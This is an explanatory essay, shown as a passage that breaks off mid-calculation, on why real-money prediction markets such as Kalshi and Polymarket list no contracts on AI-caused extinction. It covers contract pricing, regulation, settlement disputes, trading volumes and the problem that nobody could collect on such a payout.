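# Why real-money exchanges list no markets on AI-caused extinction

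## How event contracts are priced, listed and settled

An event contract is a tradable contract that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event can be almost anything with a clear outcome, such as an election, a football match or the release date of an album. Exchanges that specialise in these contracts are called prediction markets, and two American companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, dominate the business.

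Both exchanges take bets on artificial intelligence (AI). Traders can bet on which company will have the best AI model, or on whether OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will announce artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Neither exchange seems to offer a bet on whether AI will kill everyone. The usual explanations mostly concern who puts up the money, who holds it until a bet is settled, who picks the questions and who rules on the answers.

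### One trade

In a contract on whether a bill will become law by the end of the year, one trader might offer 30 cents for a Yes share, which pays $1 if the bill becomes law. Another might offer 70 cents for a No share, which pays $1 if it does not. The two offers add up to a dollar, so the exchange matches them, collects the money, and holds it until the year is over. It then pays the dollar to whoever owns the winning share. The Yes buyer makes a profit of 70 cents if the bill becomes law, and the No buyer makes 30 cents if it does not.

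Either trader can sell before then. Suppose the bill clears a committee and other people offer 45 cents for Yes. The first trader can sell for a profit of 15 cents. The buyer takes over the claim to the dollar, which stays where it was.

The exchange has no money at stake on the bill. It earns fees, and traders set the price among themselves. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures, swaps and event contracts, contrasts this with legal sports gambling, where the gambling company typically controls the odds, in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The loser cannot fail to pay, because the whole payout is on deposit from the start. This deposit, called collateral, must stay with the exchange until the contract settles or the trader sells. In much of the futures business, a trader deposits a fraction of the sum at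 risk and may owe more later, but the buyer of a 30-cent Yes share can lose at most 30 cents. The drawback is that traders cannot use the money in the meantime, which matters little for a football match but a good deal for a question about the next decade.

### Why people read the price as a probability

If a Yes share costs 60 cents, people commonly read the price as a 60% chance that the event will happen. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives this reading with the qualification "in liquid markets", but the reading needs other qualifications too.

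If a Yes share costs p and a trader estimates the probability at q, the trader expects to make an average of q − p on each Yes share and p − q on each No share. Traders whose estimates are above the price therefore have a reason to buy Yes, which pushes the price up, and those whose estimates are below it have a reason to buy No, which pushes it down. The price stops moving when the money on the two sides balances. A price of 30 cents is thus a kind of compromise among the traders, with larger stakes counting for more.

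All of this takes for granted that a dollar is worth the same to the trader whether or not the event happens. Often it is not. Let m be the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, divided by its value if it does not. Paying p for a Yes share costs the trader p in both cases, and the share returns $1 in only one of them. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives the most the trader should pay:

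p = qm / (qm + 1 − q)

When m is 1, this reduces to p = q and the price is a probability. Suppose a homeowner puts the chance of a flood at 30% and would find a dollar twice as useful after one. Then m is 2, and a Yes share on the flood is worth 46 cents to them. If a dollar would be only half as useful after the event, the same 30% chance is worth about 18 cents. For a vote on a bill or a ball game, m is close enough to 1 that people ignore it. If money would be useless after the event, m is zero, and a Yes share held to the end is worth nothing however likely the event is.

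Interest also distorts prices, most of all for unlikely events. At 4% a year, a dollar due in a week is worth almost a full dollar today, but a dollar due in five years is worth only 82 cents. A Yes share and a No share together still cost $1, so unless the exchange pays interest on the collateral, the two buyers jointly pay a dollar for something worth 82 cents. Suppose nearly everyone puts the chance of some event within five years at 1%, but a few enthusiasts have bid the Yes share up to 15 cents. A trader who bet against them by buying a No share at 85 cents would earn only about 3% a year, less than by leaving the money in the bank. The 15-cent price can therefore persist, and a newspaper may report it as a 15% chance.

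The number of traders also matters. If the highest offer to buy Yes is 5 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 40 cents, the contract has no useful price. The last trade may not be a good guide either, since it may be weeks old and may reflect one person's impulse.

### Kalshi

Kalshi has run since 2021 as a designated contract market, a type of exchange registered with the CFTC. An exchange must register this way to sell event contracts to ordinary Americans as swaps or futures.

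Until 2000, such an exchange needed the CFTC's approval before it could list a new futures contract, and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. Congress then abolished both requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service, and exchanges can now self-certify their contracts. Kalshi writes the contract, files a statement with the CFTC that it is lawful, and can open trading on the next business day. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the filing must explain and analyse how the contract complies with the law, with documentation and citations to data sources. The exchange does this analysis itself, and nobody has to approve it.

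The CFTC can still suspend a listing afterwards, while it pursues the exchange for a false certification or seeks a change in the contract's terms. It can also bring an enforcement case, for instance if the contract is too easy to manipulate. The Special Rule, a section of the Commodity Exchange Act, lets it bar certain event contracts as contrary to the public interest. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the CFTC approved new regulations on the Special Rule on 4 December 2026. Outside that rule, the CFTC describes its power to stop a self-certified contract as limited.

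The listing procedure is light enough that registered exchanges listed about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, up from 131 in 2021 and about five a year from 2006 to 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some exchanges began filing one broad template to cover many possible variations. CFTC staff issued an advisory against this practice in July 2026, which Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026) describes. The subject doesn't have to be important either. White, in *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there*, found Kalshi offering a contract on the bridesmaids at Taylor Swift's wedding.

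Kalshi also settles its contracts itself. For each contract, it files rules with the CFTC specifying what counts as a Yes and which outside source it will rely on, such as a government agency's published figure. These rules determine who gets paid, even when they differ from the everyday meaning of the question. In February 2026, for example, traders on Kalshi could bet that Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would no longer hold that office by 1 March. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February. He no longer held the office, but the rules had an exception for death, so Kalshi settled the contract at the last price before he died instead of paying Yes holders $1 per contract. A proposed class action over some $54 million in positions followed, and Kalshi refunded fees and net losses.

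### Polymarket

Polymarket began in 2020 without registering with anyone. In 2022 it paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty, barred American customers and continued operating abroad. That international platform is still what most people mean by "Polymarket". It runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company keeps, and customers pay in cryptocurrency. The CFTC does not regulate the platform, so Polymarket does not certify contracts before listing them there. Americans are still barred, though some get in by disguising their location. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the platform is "where anything goes" (*Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, 2026).

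Polymarket settles its markets differently from Kalshi, using a system called UMA, which has its own digital token. Once the event is over, someone proposes an answer, which stands unless someone else challenges it within a set period. By UMA's own figures, 99.8% of proposals go through without a vote. If a dispute reaches a vote, people who have deposited UMA tokens vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins if holders of at least 65% of the deposited tokens agree on it; otherwise they vote again. Those who abstain or vote with the minority forfeit part of their deposit to the majority.

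The penalty is meant to make voters careful, but it also gives them a reason to guess how others will vote, even when that differs from the right answer. In 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, would appear in a suit before July, with "consensus of credible reporting" as the test. The contract drew more than $237 million in trades. In June he came to a NATO summit in clothes that many news outlets called a suit. The first proposed answer was Yes, but after a challenge the contract settled as No on the ground that no such consensus existed. Critics pointed out that votes are weighted by tokens held, so a few large holders can decide the outcome, although nobody has substantiated any manipulation in this case. Whether an AI system "caused" a disaster could be disputed in a similar way, so contracts on such questions will need very careful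 drafting.

Since the end of 2025 Polymarket has had a second exchange, Polymarket US, which it got by buying a company that already had a licence. Like Kalshi, Polymarket US is a designated contract market. Customers pay in dollars and have a much narrower choice of contracts, and executives told the Associated Press that they keep it separate from the international platform. In November 2026 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, approved a Polymarket brokerage that would take customers' orders, with every position fully collateralized at the time of the trade. The brokerage still needed approval from the CFTC before it could open, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says NFA Approved PM Derivatives as FCM* (2026). The CFTC was also investigating Polymarket at the time, according to a Reuters report cited in a Taiwanese article, 品傳媒's *Polymarket子公司獲美國期貨協會核准為期貨經紀商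 仍待CFTC放行* (2026).

### Who picks the questions, and how much people trade

On all three exchanges, the company decides what to list. Traders can suggest questions but cannot open markets themselves. Manifold, a smaller site, lets any user write a question, start trading on it at once and later declare the answer. It can allow this because it uses play money, a site currency that nobody can cash out. So a question's absence from Kalshi or Polymarket means only that their staff have not listed it, and people may still want to trade it.

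Exchanges have plenty of customers to whom they could offer a market on AI-caused extinction. The CFTC put trading on all its registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion for 2025. In April 2026 alone, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket's international platform did about $24 billion, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026). Commercial trackers have since published much higher figures. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume falls 15% in August* (2026) gives $45.33 billion for August, including $37.17 billion on Kalshi. Gayed's investor newsletter *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (2026) cites a count of $120.73 billion for October in the United States alone, though the jump is steep enough to treat the figure with some caution.

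These totals overstate the money at risk. Pew counts every contract at the $1 it might pay, whatever the buyer paid for it, so a one-cent bet adds a full dollar to the volume. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency have made up about nine-tenths of trading on both platforms since July 2024, and AI is only one of the many subjects in the remaining tenth. Long waits do not seem to deter traders, at least when the subject is popular. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counted $2.7 billion in trades on the 2026 elections and roughly $3 billion already on those of 2028.

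### The missing contract

Kalshi can list a new contract after one filing and a day's wait, and Polymarket's international platform can list one without a filing. Both already list milestone contracts, which are event contracts on AI progress such as a model release, a ranking or an announcement. But neither appears to list an extinction contract, which would pay if AI caused human extinction by a set date.

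One explanation for the lack of markets on AI-caused extinction is that too few people would trade them to make them worth listing. A more basic objection is that nobody could collect on a Yes share, since it would pay only when its owner and the exchange were both gone. Some hold that US law forbids these contracts. Exchanges may also be able to list them and find traders, but fear the scandal of selling bets on everyone's death.

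## The AI contracts on offer, and the view that extinction would draw too few traders

In March 2026, PredictMarketCap's *AI Markets*, a page that gathers listings from Kalshi, Polymarket and two smaller exchanges, showed 550 AI contracts with $79.1 million in trades. That count is somewhat high because exchanges usually split one question, such as which company will have the best model, into a separate contract for each company. The page also includes contracts only loosely related to AI, such as several on when SpaceX will go public and at what price.

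### What traders can bet on

In the most familiar kind of milestone contract, traders bet on which company will have the best model on a given date. *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026), published on 13 October 2026, reported Polymarket's prices for the end of that month: 70 cents for Google, 23 cents for Anthropic and less than a cent for OpenAI. Meta's price had risen from about 1.5 cents to 3.5 after it released new models. Some of these contracts cover a single day, such as one Polymarket offered in June on which model would be the best on the 13th. A longer contract, on Anthropic having the best model at the end of June, had drawn $1.82 million by then, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading data.

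"Best" here means first on a public leaderboard. Kalshi's weekly contracts use Arena, where members of the public vote on which model gave the better answer. Another set of Kalshi contracts uses LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly rewrite the questions so that models can't memorise the answers. These contracts pay on whichever company has the highest average coding score at 10 a.m. New York time on 31 December 2026, and later corrections to the scores don't count. The set covers nine companies, and if any other company comes first, all nine contracts pay nothing. In late August traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, which was then leading. A panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35%, slightly below OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

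In 2025, Polymarket ran an odder contract on test scores, which paid Yes only if none of five events happened between 19 September and the end of the year. These included an AI scoring at least 90% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test; an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad; and *Time* magazine naming AI its person of the year. Struct shows $211,000 in trades by 1,278 people, and Yes shares were selling for 99.9 cents by the end.

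Bets on when AI models will be released can draw a lot of money in a short time, or almost none. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* puts the bets on OpenAI's latest model at nearly $10 million in one week. In March 2026, PredictMarketCap showed $997,000 in trades on whether Anthropic would release Claude 5 by the end of the month, but $899 on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5.5 by 15 April. A Yes share on GPT-6 coming out by the end of 2026 cost 78 cents at the time, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

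Contracts on AI legislation draw less trading. Kalshi's contract on AI regulation by the start of 2027 stood at 26 cents in March, after only $33,000 in trades. Polymarket's contract on whether a moratorium on AI data centers would pass before 2027 stood at 96.9 cents on 27 April, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*.

Contracts on business news attract more trading. The busiest contract that PredictMarketCap displayed, with $7.5 million in trades on Kalshi, was on whether there would be more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025. In August Polymarket opened a contract on Anthropic's value when it goes public. By 4 November a value of $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion was trading at 65.5 cents, and Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave the total traded as $319,365. There are also gloomier contracts, though the harm they cover is to investors. In March a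 contract on a downturn in the AI industry by the end of 2026 cost 23 cents. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) reported that on 10 October Polymarket was advertising a 6% chance of the bubble bursting by the end of the year.

### A contract on an announcement

Polymarket's "OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?" is the contract closest to the large questions about AI. It pays Yes only if, by 31 December 2026, OpenAI "or an official representative of the company announces" the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Polymarket settles it mainly on official information from OpenAI, with "a consensus of credible reporting" as a secondary source.

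So the contract pays on OpenAI's statement, regardless of what its systems can do. Yes holders would get nothing if OpenAI built a system that could do every job without announcing it, but they would get their dollar if it put the label on a mediocre chatbot. A system from Google or Anthropic would not count, however capable.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra showed how awkward this can get. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contracts and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". The headline of *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) was that OpenAI says the model marks the beginning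 of the "AGI era".

A Yes holder could argue that a company's president is plainly an official representative and that the press had treated the remark as an announcement. A No holder could reply that Brockman had avoided making the announcement when reporters invited him to. This resembles the dispute over Zelenskyy's suit, and people could join it without knowing anything about GPT-6 Astra.

Despite the interest in AGI, the contract has drawn little trading. Its price was 16 cents in late April 2026 and about 12 or 13 cents in June, by which time 504 people had traded $78,000 on it. Struct puts the fees at $71. A similar question with more time to run drew more trading. In January 2026 Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet, showed $507,000 in trades on "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", a name that Kalshi uses. The prices were 23 cents for before 2028 and 40 cents for before 2030.

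### The evidence that extinction contracts are absent

None of these contracts is about AI killing people. PredictMarketCap sorts its listings into best models, release dates, business deals, industry signals and robotics, and has no heading for accidents or catastrophes. Web searches on 6 December 2026 found no extinction contract on Polymarket.

This is decent evidence, but not proof. In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, that Polymarket settles about a thousand contracts a month and Kalshi closer to five thousand, so a small extinction contract could have opened and closed without leaving much trace. The evidence is weaker for Kalshi than for Polymarket because it comes from other sites' copies of Kalshi's listings, not from a search of the exchange's full catalogue. It seems safe to say only that no prominent extinction contract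 exists now.

Alexander also noticed the gap. His list of the questions about the future that important disagreements depend on included "Will AI be misaligned?", meaning roughly whether AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend. He suggested that Polymarket and Kalshi might not have the right questions.

Manifold, a play-money site, has questions about extinction because its users write their own. One is about which organisation would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity. It seems to have attracted only nine traders, according to a copy on the site Mantic, but a question about responsibility is a poor test of interest in whether extinction will happen.

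### The case that too few people would trade

An exchange earns fees on trades, so it wants contracts that people trade a lot. Suppose someone puts the same $100 into a new weekly contract every Monday. Over a year the exchange handles $5,200 of that person's bets. If the $100 goes into a contract that runs until 2035, it may change hands only once, and it earns no interest until then. An exchange with limited staff would rather have them write more weekly contracts than one that runs for years.

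Sport suits this business because there are games every day, the result is clear by the evening, and the winners have money to bet on the next one. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Kalshi and Polymarket took $5.7 billion in bets on the World Cup final, about seventy times what PredictMarketCap had counted for all 550 AI contracts. Even an ordinary game can draw far more trading than an AI contract. Orrery's *AI prediction markets* ranks AI contracts by the past day's trading, and one day in April 2026 its top entry was a basketball game between the Detroit Pistons and the Orlando Magic, apparently filed there by mistake, with $4.8 million in trades. The busiest real AI contract, on OpenAI having the best model at the end of the month, had $307,000.

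An extinction contract would lack the attractions of a basketball game. It would not resolve this week or this year, and its price would probably stay flat for months at a time. Little news would bear on it directly. A new model might make some people more worried and others less, with no score to show who was right. Alexander explains the missing questions similarly. Some have long horizons, some are conditional, and some are hard to settle. These problems may be solvable, but he sees little reason for an exchange to work on them while it can "go to the moon on sports bets".

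### Schwarz's count of useful contracts

The best data on what people trade comes from a study Dan Schwarz published in the magazine Asterisk (2026). Schwarz set up Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. He considers himself an optimist about prediction markets, but his company competes with them, and he ends the article by predicting that people will prefer to ask a chatbot.

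Schwarz took every contract on Kalshi and Polymarket from 1 January 2024 to 8 March 2026, about 194,000, and added a sample of older ones from Kalshi for comparison. He first removed categories he considered useless as information, such as sports, cryptocurrency prices, celebrities, weather and company earnings, which left 13,500. He then used his company's AI tools to sort the rest by what a reader might learn from them: warnings of risks, the meaning of the news, the likely course of policy, whether leaders will do what they say, or something new. He ended up with 6,797 contracts that might be useful to somebody, about 3.5% of the original number. Schwarz decided for himself what counted as useful, and other readers might choose differently. A farmer, for example, might find the weather contracts useful.

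Most trading was on other subjects. Schwarz estimated that sports made up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up more than 80% of Polymarket's. Astral Codex Ten put sports at 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket in January 2026. The useful contracts had about $466 million in trades a month at the time of the study, down from $534 million around the 2024 election, even though the exchanges had grown enormously in between.

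Schwarz found a few dozen AI contracts, with $25 million in trades, about which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates. PredictMarketCap's total of $79.1 million is much higher because it includes contracts on layoffs, share sales and the like. Schwarz argued that a week is too short for anyone to plan around and that AI experts don't regard Arena's votes as a credible measure of which model is best. In his view, the exchanges run these contracts for people who enjoy betting on them.

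COVID-19 is the most telling example for the demand explanation. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it offered the sort of contract that economists had been asking for, with weekly questions on case numbers and vaccinations. These contracts averaged $8,000 in trades each. One was on whether Germany would have more than 35,000 cases in the week ending 28 December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it traded at 3 cents, and it eventually paid Yes. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices either. On this view, a hypothetical disaster from AI has little chance of attracting enough traders if a pandemic that had already killed millions of people could not.

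Schwarz also tested whether heavier trading makes prices more accurate. He compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes, using two measures. One was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the price and the result, with a Yes counting as 1 and a No as 0. The other was a check on whether, for example, about 70% of the events priced at 70 cents took place. Contracts that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, were more accurate when people traded them more. Shorter contracts showed no statistically significant link. Schwarz suggests that the busiest short contracts may attract people who trade for fun and know little, or that a few big bettors may account for most of the money.

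An extinction contract would almost certainly last longer than 90 days, putting it in the group where thin trading goes with poor prices. An exchange that listed one could expect little in fees, and the price might not be worth quoting in the press, which would remove the other reason to list it.

### Grim subjects that people do trade

The largest group of contracts in Schwarz's own data is evidence against the demand explanation. He counted 2,821 risk-warning contracts with $3.8 billion in trades, more than he found for news, policy and leaders' promises combined. By the end of 2025, the median contract in this group had drawn $82,000 in trades, compared with about $44,000 for leaders' promises, $30,000 for policy and $13,000 for interpreting the news.

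Many of these contracts are about people dying. Geopolitical risk is the largest category, and 199 of the contracts are on armed conflicts and settle daily or weekly. Traders could bet on whether Pakistan would strike India by Friday, or whether the United States would have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026. So squeamishness doesn't stop people from trading on disasters, and Polymarket's customers seem, if anything, keen to do so.

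Someone who favours the demand explanation can reply that wars are in the news and AI extinction is not. This reply has some merit. Schwarz observes that a story must already be quite big before it attracts enough traders to give a useful price, so prediction markets are good for tracking known risks but not for discovering new ones. Wars also bring new events nearly every day and allow bets that settle within days, and an extinction contract would lack both advantages.

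But news coverage can't be the only factor, since nothing was more in the news in 2021 than COVID-19. The figures for Kalshi's COVID contracts may have been low because Kalshi had only just opened, had few customers, and did not yet have sports to bring them in. An average of $8,000 on a new exchange in 2021 is weak evidence of what the same contracts would draw on an exchange that handles billions of dollars a month. Contracts on weekly case counts are also rather dry. The COVID and war contracts differ in subject, wording and the size of the exchange, and Schwarz's figures can't separate the effects of these differences.

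In September 2026, an online panic broke out after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers debate the chance of human extinction and put numbers on it, often 10% or 20%. It began with a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A prediction market could have produced its own estimate within hours. Polymarket's international platform needs nobody's approval to open a contract, and it had opened its contract on Anthropic's share sale only three weeks before. Yet the searches in December found no sign that it had listed anything on extinction, which suggests that a lack of headlines was not the only obstacle.

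That test is suggestive at most. Reading about p(doom), the field's term for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, is free, and many of the people who were frightened in September have probably never used a prediction market. No one outside the companies knows whether Polymarket's staff considered such a contract and expected it to draw too few traders.

A simpler and stronger objection is that Kalshi and Polymarket routinely list contracts that hardly anyone trades. The one on GPT-5.5 had $899 in trades. In Kalshi's LiveBench contract, the shares for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu had no bids in late August. Polymarket had earned $71 from the AGI contract by June 2026 and nothing from the 2025 bundle of test scores, on which Struct shows no fees. If the exchanges rejected contracts for lack of revenue, they would have rejected these too.

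A distant deadline doesn't put exchanges off either. Since August 2025, Kalshi has had a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before 1 August 2099. It was priced at about 11 cents in April 2026, according to *kalshi scraper*, a data set on Hugging Face. Most of today's traders won't live to the deadline, when Musk would be 128, though the contract must be settled earlier if he dies. An extinction contract with a deadline of 2030 or 2040 would be much shorter.

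So low demand would explain a small extinction market much better than it explains the lack of one. It may still be part of the explanation, because a contract that brings in $71 is worth listing only if it causes no trouble. One letter from a regulator or one week of bad press would cost an exchange far more than that. War contracts bring in enough fees that an exchange may decide to put up with the trouble.

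A person may find the question gripping, put the chance of extinction at 20%, see Yes shares on sale for 2 cents, and still not buy them, because if extinction happened, nobody would be left to collect the payout and there would be nothing to spend it on. Boredom with the subject is a poor explanation for why demand would be low after September 2026.

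## The view that nobody could collect

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% may still be reasonable to turn down a Yes share at 2 cents, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout. The economist Robin Hanson called this "an obvious problem forecasting the end of the world" in *Refuge Markets*, published on Overcoming Bias. The problem also distorts the value of No shares, and the two distortions together would leave a price unrelated to the risk.

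### Why the price would go to zero

An extinction contract might have a deadline at the end of 2040, with Yes shares at 20 cents and No shares at 80. One trader, a believer, puts the chance of extinction at 50%, and another, a sceptic, puts it at 1%. This example ignores interest for now.

A believer who buys Yes for 20 cents loses that money if humanity survives. If humanity dies out, the believer is owed a dollar that nobody can hand over or spend, so the believer can't gain either way. A believer who buys No for 80 cents makes 20 cents if humanity survives, and otherwise loses money that would have been useless by then. The No share therefore looks like a risk-free profit to the sceptic, and even to someone who thinks extinction is as likely as not.

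As before, p is the price of a Yes share and q is a trader's estimate of the probability. Counting only money that someone can still spend, a No buyer expects to gain (1 − q)p on each share, and a Yes buyer expects to lose the same amount. A higher q shrinks both figures but never turns the loss into a gain. This agrees with the earlier pricing formula when m, the relative value of a dollar after the event, is zero.

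People normally trade because they disagree, but in a market on AI-caused extinction, believers and sceptics would all want to buy No. With nobody wanting Yes, its price would fall to zero whether traders thought the risk was 1% or 90%. A newspaper reader who found that price reassuring would be misled.

Lesser catastrophes also distort prices, but less completely. For a nuclear war, m is low and varies from person to person, while for extinction it is zero for everyone. In the discussion of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a LessWrong forum post, an Australian describes being tempted to bet on nuclear war. Australia's government seemed more likely than most to keep working afterwards, so a Yes share would be worth more to an Australian than to most other traders. However, the contracts pay in US dollars, which might not be worth much by then.

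Some people would have little use for the dollar a No share pays, either. *Bets on an Extreme Future* attributes to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about AI, the view that technology will affect humanity's future in an extreme way, for good or ill. Money might lose its meaning in an extreme utopia as well as after extinction. A trader who expects one or the other has little reason to buy either share. The absence of such traders would thin the market further, but it wouldn't make the price depend on q.

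### The cost of waiting

Interest makes the free money in the No share less attractive. Suppose the Yes price has fallen to 1 cent. A trader who buys a No share at 99 cents and holds it for 14 years makes one cent. The same 99 cents in a bank at 4% would grow to about $1.71.

The trader's view of the risk doesn't affect this comparison, because extinction would wipe out the bank account along with the share. At 4% interest, a dollar due in 14 years is worth about 58 cents today, so even someone certain that humanity will survive does better with the bank unless a No share costs less than that. This requires a Yes price above 42 cents. At any lower Yes price, nobody with access to a 4% account has a financial reason to correct it.

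The simple version of the argument therefore needs amending. If traders prefer to have their money sooner, the price could settle at zero or anywhere else within a wide range, and we still couldn't infer anything about the risk from it. This preference is a familiar problem with long-dated contracts. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, list it alongside gambling laws and a lack of participants among the things that have held prediction markets back.

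An exchange can fix much of this by paying interest on collateral, as Kalshi does. It pays 3.5% a year on customers' cash and open positions, including the collateral behind them, but only to eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250. When Kalshi introduced the scheme, at 4.05%, it told customers they no longer had to choose between earning interest at a bank and making a trade.

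At 3.5% interest, the 99-cent No share would return about $1.61 after 14 years, if its price held steady and the trader left the interest in the account. That is 10 cents less than the same money would return in a bank account paying 4%, but a cent more than in one paying 3.5%. The Yes price needed to make No a better choice than the 4% account drops from 42 cents to about 10. If the exchange matched the bank's rate, that price would drop to zero. But Kalshi can change its rate at any time, so nobody can count on 3.5% until 2040.

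Polymarket is less generous, paying holders a 4% reward only in eligible markets on its international platform, according to its *Positions & Tokens*. In terms posted by March 2026, Polymarket said the reward was meant "to keep long-term pricing accurate". The 13 events eligible at that time were all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine. Holders of an extinction contract would earn no reward unless Polymarket added it to the list.

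Paying interest would bring back the people who want to sell overpriced Yes shares, and their selling would push the price towards zero. But the price would be close to zero whatever the risk of extinction, so it would be no better as a forecast.

An exchange could also ask traders to lock up less money. In March 2026 a Kalshi affiliate got a licence that would let it offer margin trading, in which traders deposit only part of the sum at risk, though the CFTC still had to approve changes to Kalshi's rulebooks (Bloomberg Government, *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros*, 2026). On 18 May a group of senators urged the CFTC to prohibit such margin trading (U.S. Senate letter, 2026). In September Kalshi still asked the CFTC to allow it for a few large traders and some contracts (Tupikova, *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, 2026; on the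 limit to some contracts, see also Hoffman, *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, 2026).

Trading on margin would suit people who buy No on extinction, because they lose the bet only if everyone is dead, and the exchange would then never have to collect from them. But they could still be forced out earlier. If a panic raised the Yes price from 2 cents to 40, the exchange would normally demand a bigger deposit from No holders, and anyone who couldn't find the cash would have to sell at a loss. That loss could bankrupt them even if they were right that extinction wouldn't happen.

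### Selling before the end

The same panic would give Yes holders a chance to sell at a profit, which is the best reply to the claim that Yes shares are worthless. A trader who had bought at 2 cents in August 2026 might have sold at 10 cents in September, when the online panic about extinction broke out, and received five times the original stake in time to spend it.

The trader needs a buyer, who will also need a buyer. On the last afternoon before the deadline, a Yes share can pay only if everyone dies within hours, so nobody should give anything for it. Anyone considering buying on the previous day should foresee this and give nothing either. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, applies to every earlier day, back to the day the contract opens. A trader who follows it won't pay anything, however frightened other people may become.

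The logic is valid, but it holds only if traders on every day of the contract expect later traders to reason the same way. A contract opened at the end of 2026 with a deadline at the end of 2040 has more than 5,000 days. Someone who suspects that a less careful buyer will turn up next year has a good reason to buy now. People buy cryptocurrency tokens that pay no income for the same reason. A real extinction contract would therefore probably trade above zero, at least in its early years, and some Yes holders would make money.

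Traders would be betting on other people's fear. If the price rose from 3 cents to 10 after a worrying test result, the rise might mean traders took the result seriously, but the new price would not mean a 10% chance of extinction. Traders who all put the risk at 1% might pay 10 cents if they expected a scare, and traders who all put it at 50% might refuse if they expected no scare that year.

Resale also depends on extinction coming with enough warning for Yes holders to sell. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* argues that many existential risks would leave survivors or take some time to reach extinction, so uncollectable bets aren't the main flaw in these markets. The bigger flaw, it argues, is that a rational person who bets on disaster makes money only if the disaster happens. Someone who correctly put the risk at 2% a year would probably lose for decades and look like a crank. The paper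 suggests betting instead on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon. These happen repeatedly, so the results would correct both optimists and pessimists. But someone would still have to work out how near misses relate to extinction.

Hanson's solution was for traders to buy and sell tickets to a refuge, such as a mine stocked with years of food and power, so that the last buyer would hold something of value. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers would live there with ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and a ticket would entitle its holder to one of the amateur places for a set period. Each refuge would have a matching resort with its own tickets. Some tickets would be valid only if, say, the United States and Russia had just broken off relations. The price of the resort ticket would rise with the chance of a break, and the price of the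 refuge ticket would rise with both that chance and the chance that a disaster would follow, so the two prices together would indicate the danger.

A refuge ticket keeps its value despite backward induction, because whoever holds it on the last day gets a bed in the mine. Hanson admitted that the idea was silly. A commenter objected that in a real crisis those in power would confiscate the tickets, which seems likely enough. A sealed mine is also a better defence against a pandemic than against AI, since an AI system that was able to kill everyone else and meant to might well kill the people inside too. If traders thought so, they would pay little more for a refuge ticket than for a week at the resort, even if they considered extinction very likely.

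### Paying the believer first

A simpler way round the problem is for the sceptic to pay now and the believer to repay the money with something extra if the world is still there, since the believer has no use for money after the end of the world. In a post, the economist Garett Jones (2012) calls this an "uninsurance policy", because the issuer collects the premium up front and pays out only if things turn out fine. For a dollar today, he suggests a repayment of $2 after a dozen years if the believer can put up collateral, and perhaps $4 if not.

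How much should the believer agree to repay? Suppose the believer receives $100 and spends it at once. The repayment R falls due in T years, and r is the yearly interest rate. If the world survives, R dollars at that date are worth R/(1 + r)^T today. If it doesn't, the believer pays nothing. The expected cost today is therefore (1 − q)R/(1 + r)^T, and setting it equal to the $100 gives the break-even repayment:

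R = 100(1 + r)^T / (1 − q)

At an interest rate of 4%, the figures for a ten-year bet are as follows.

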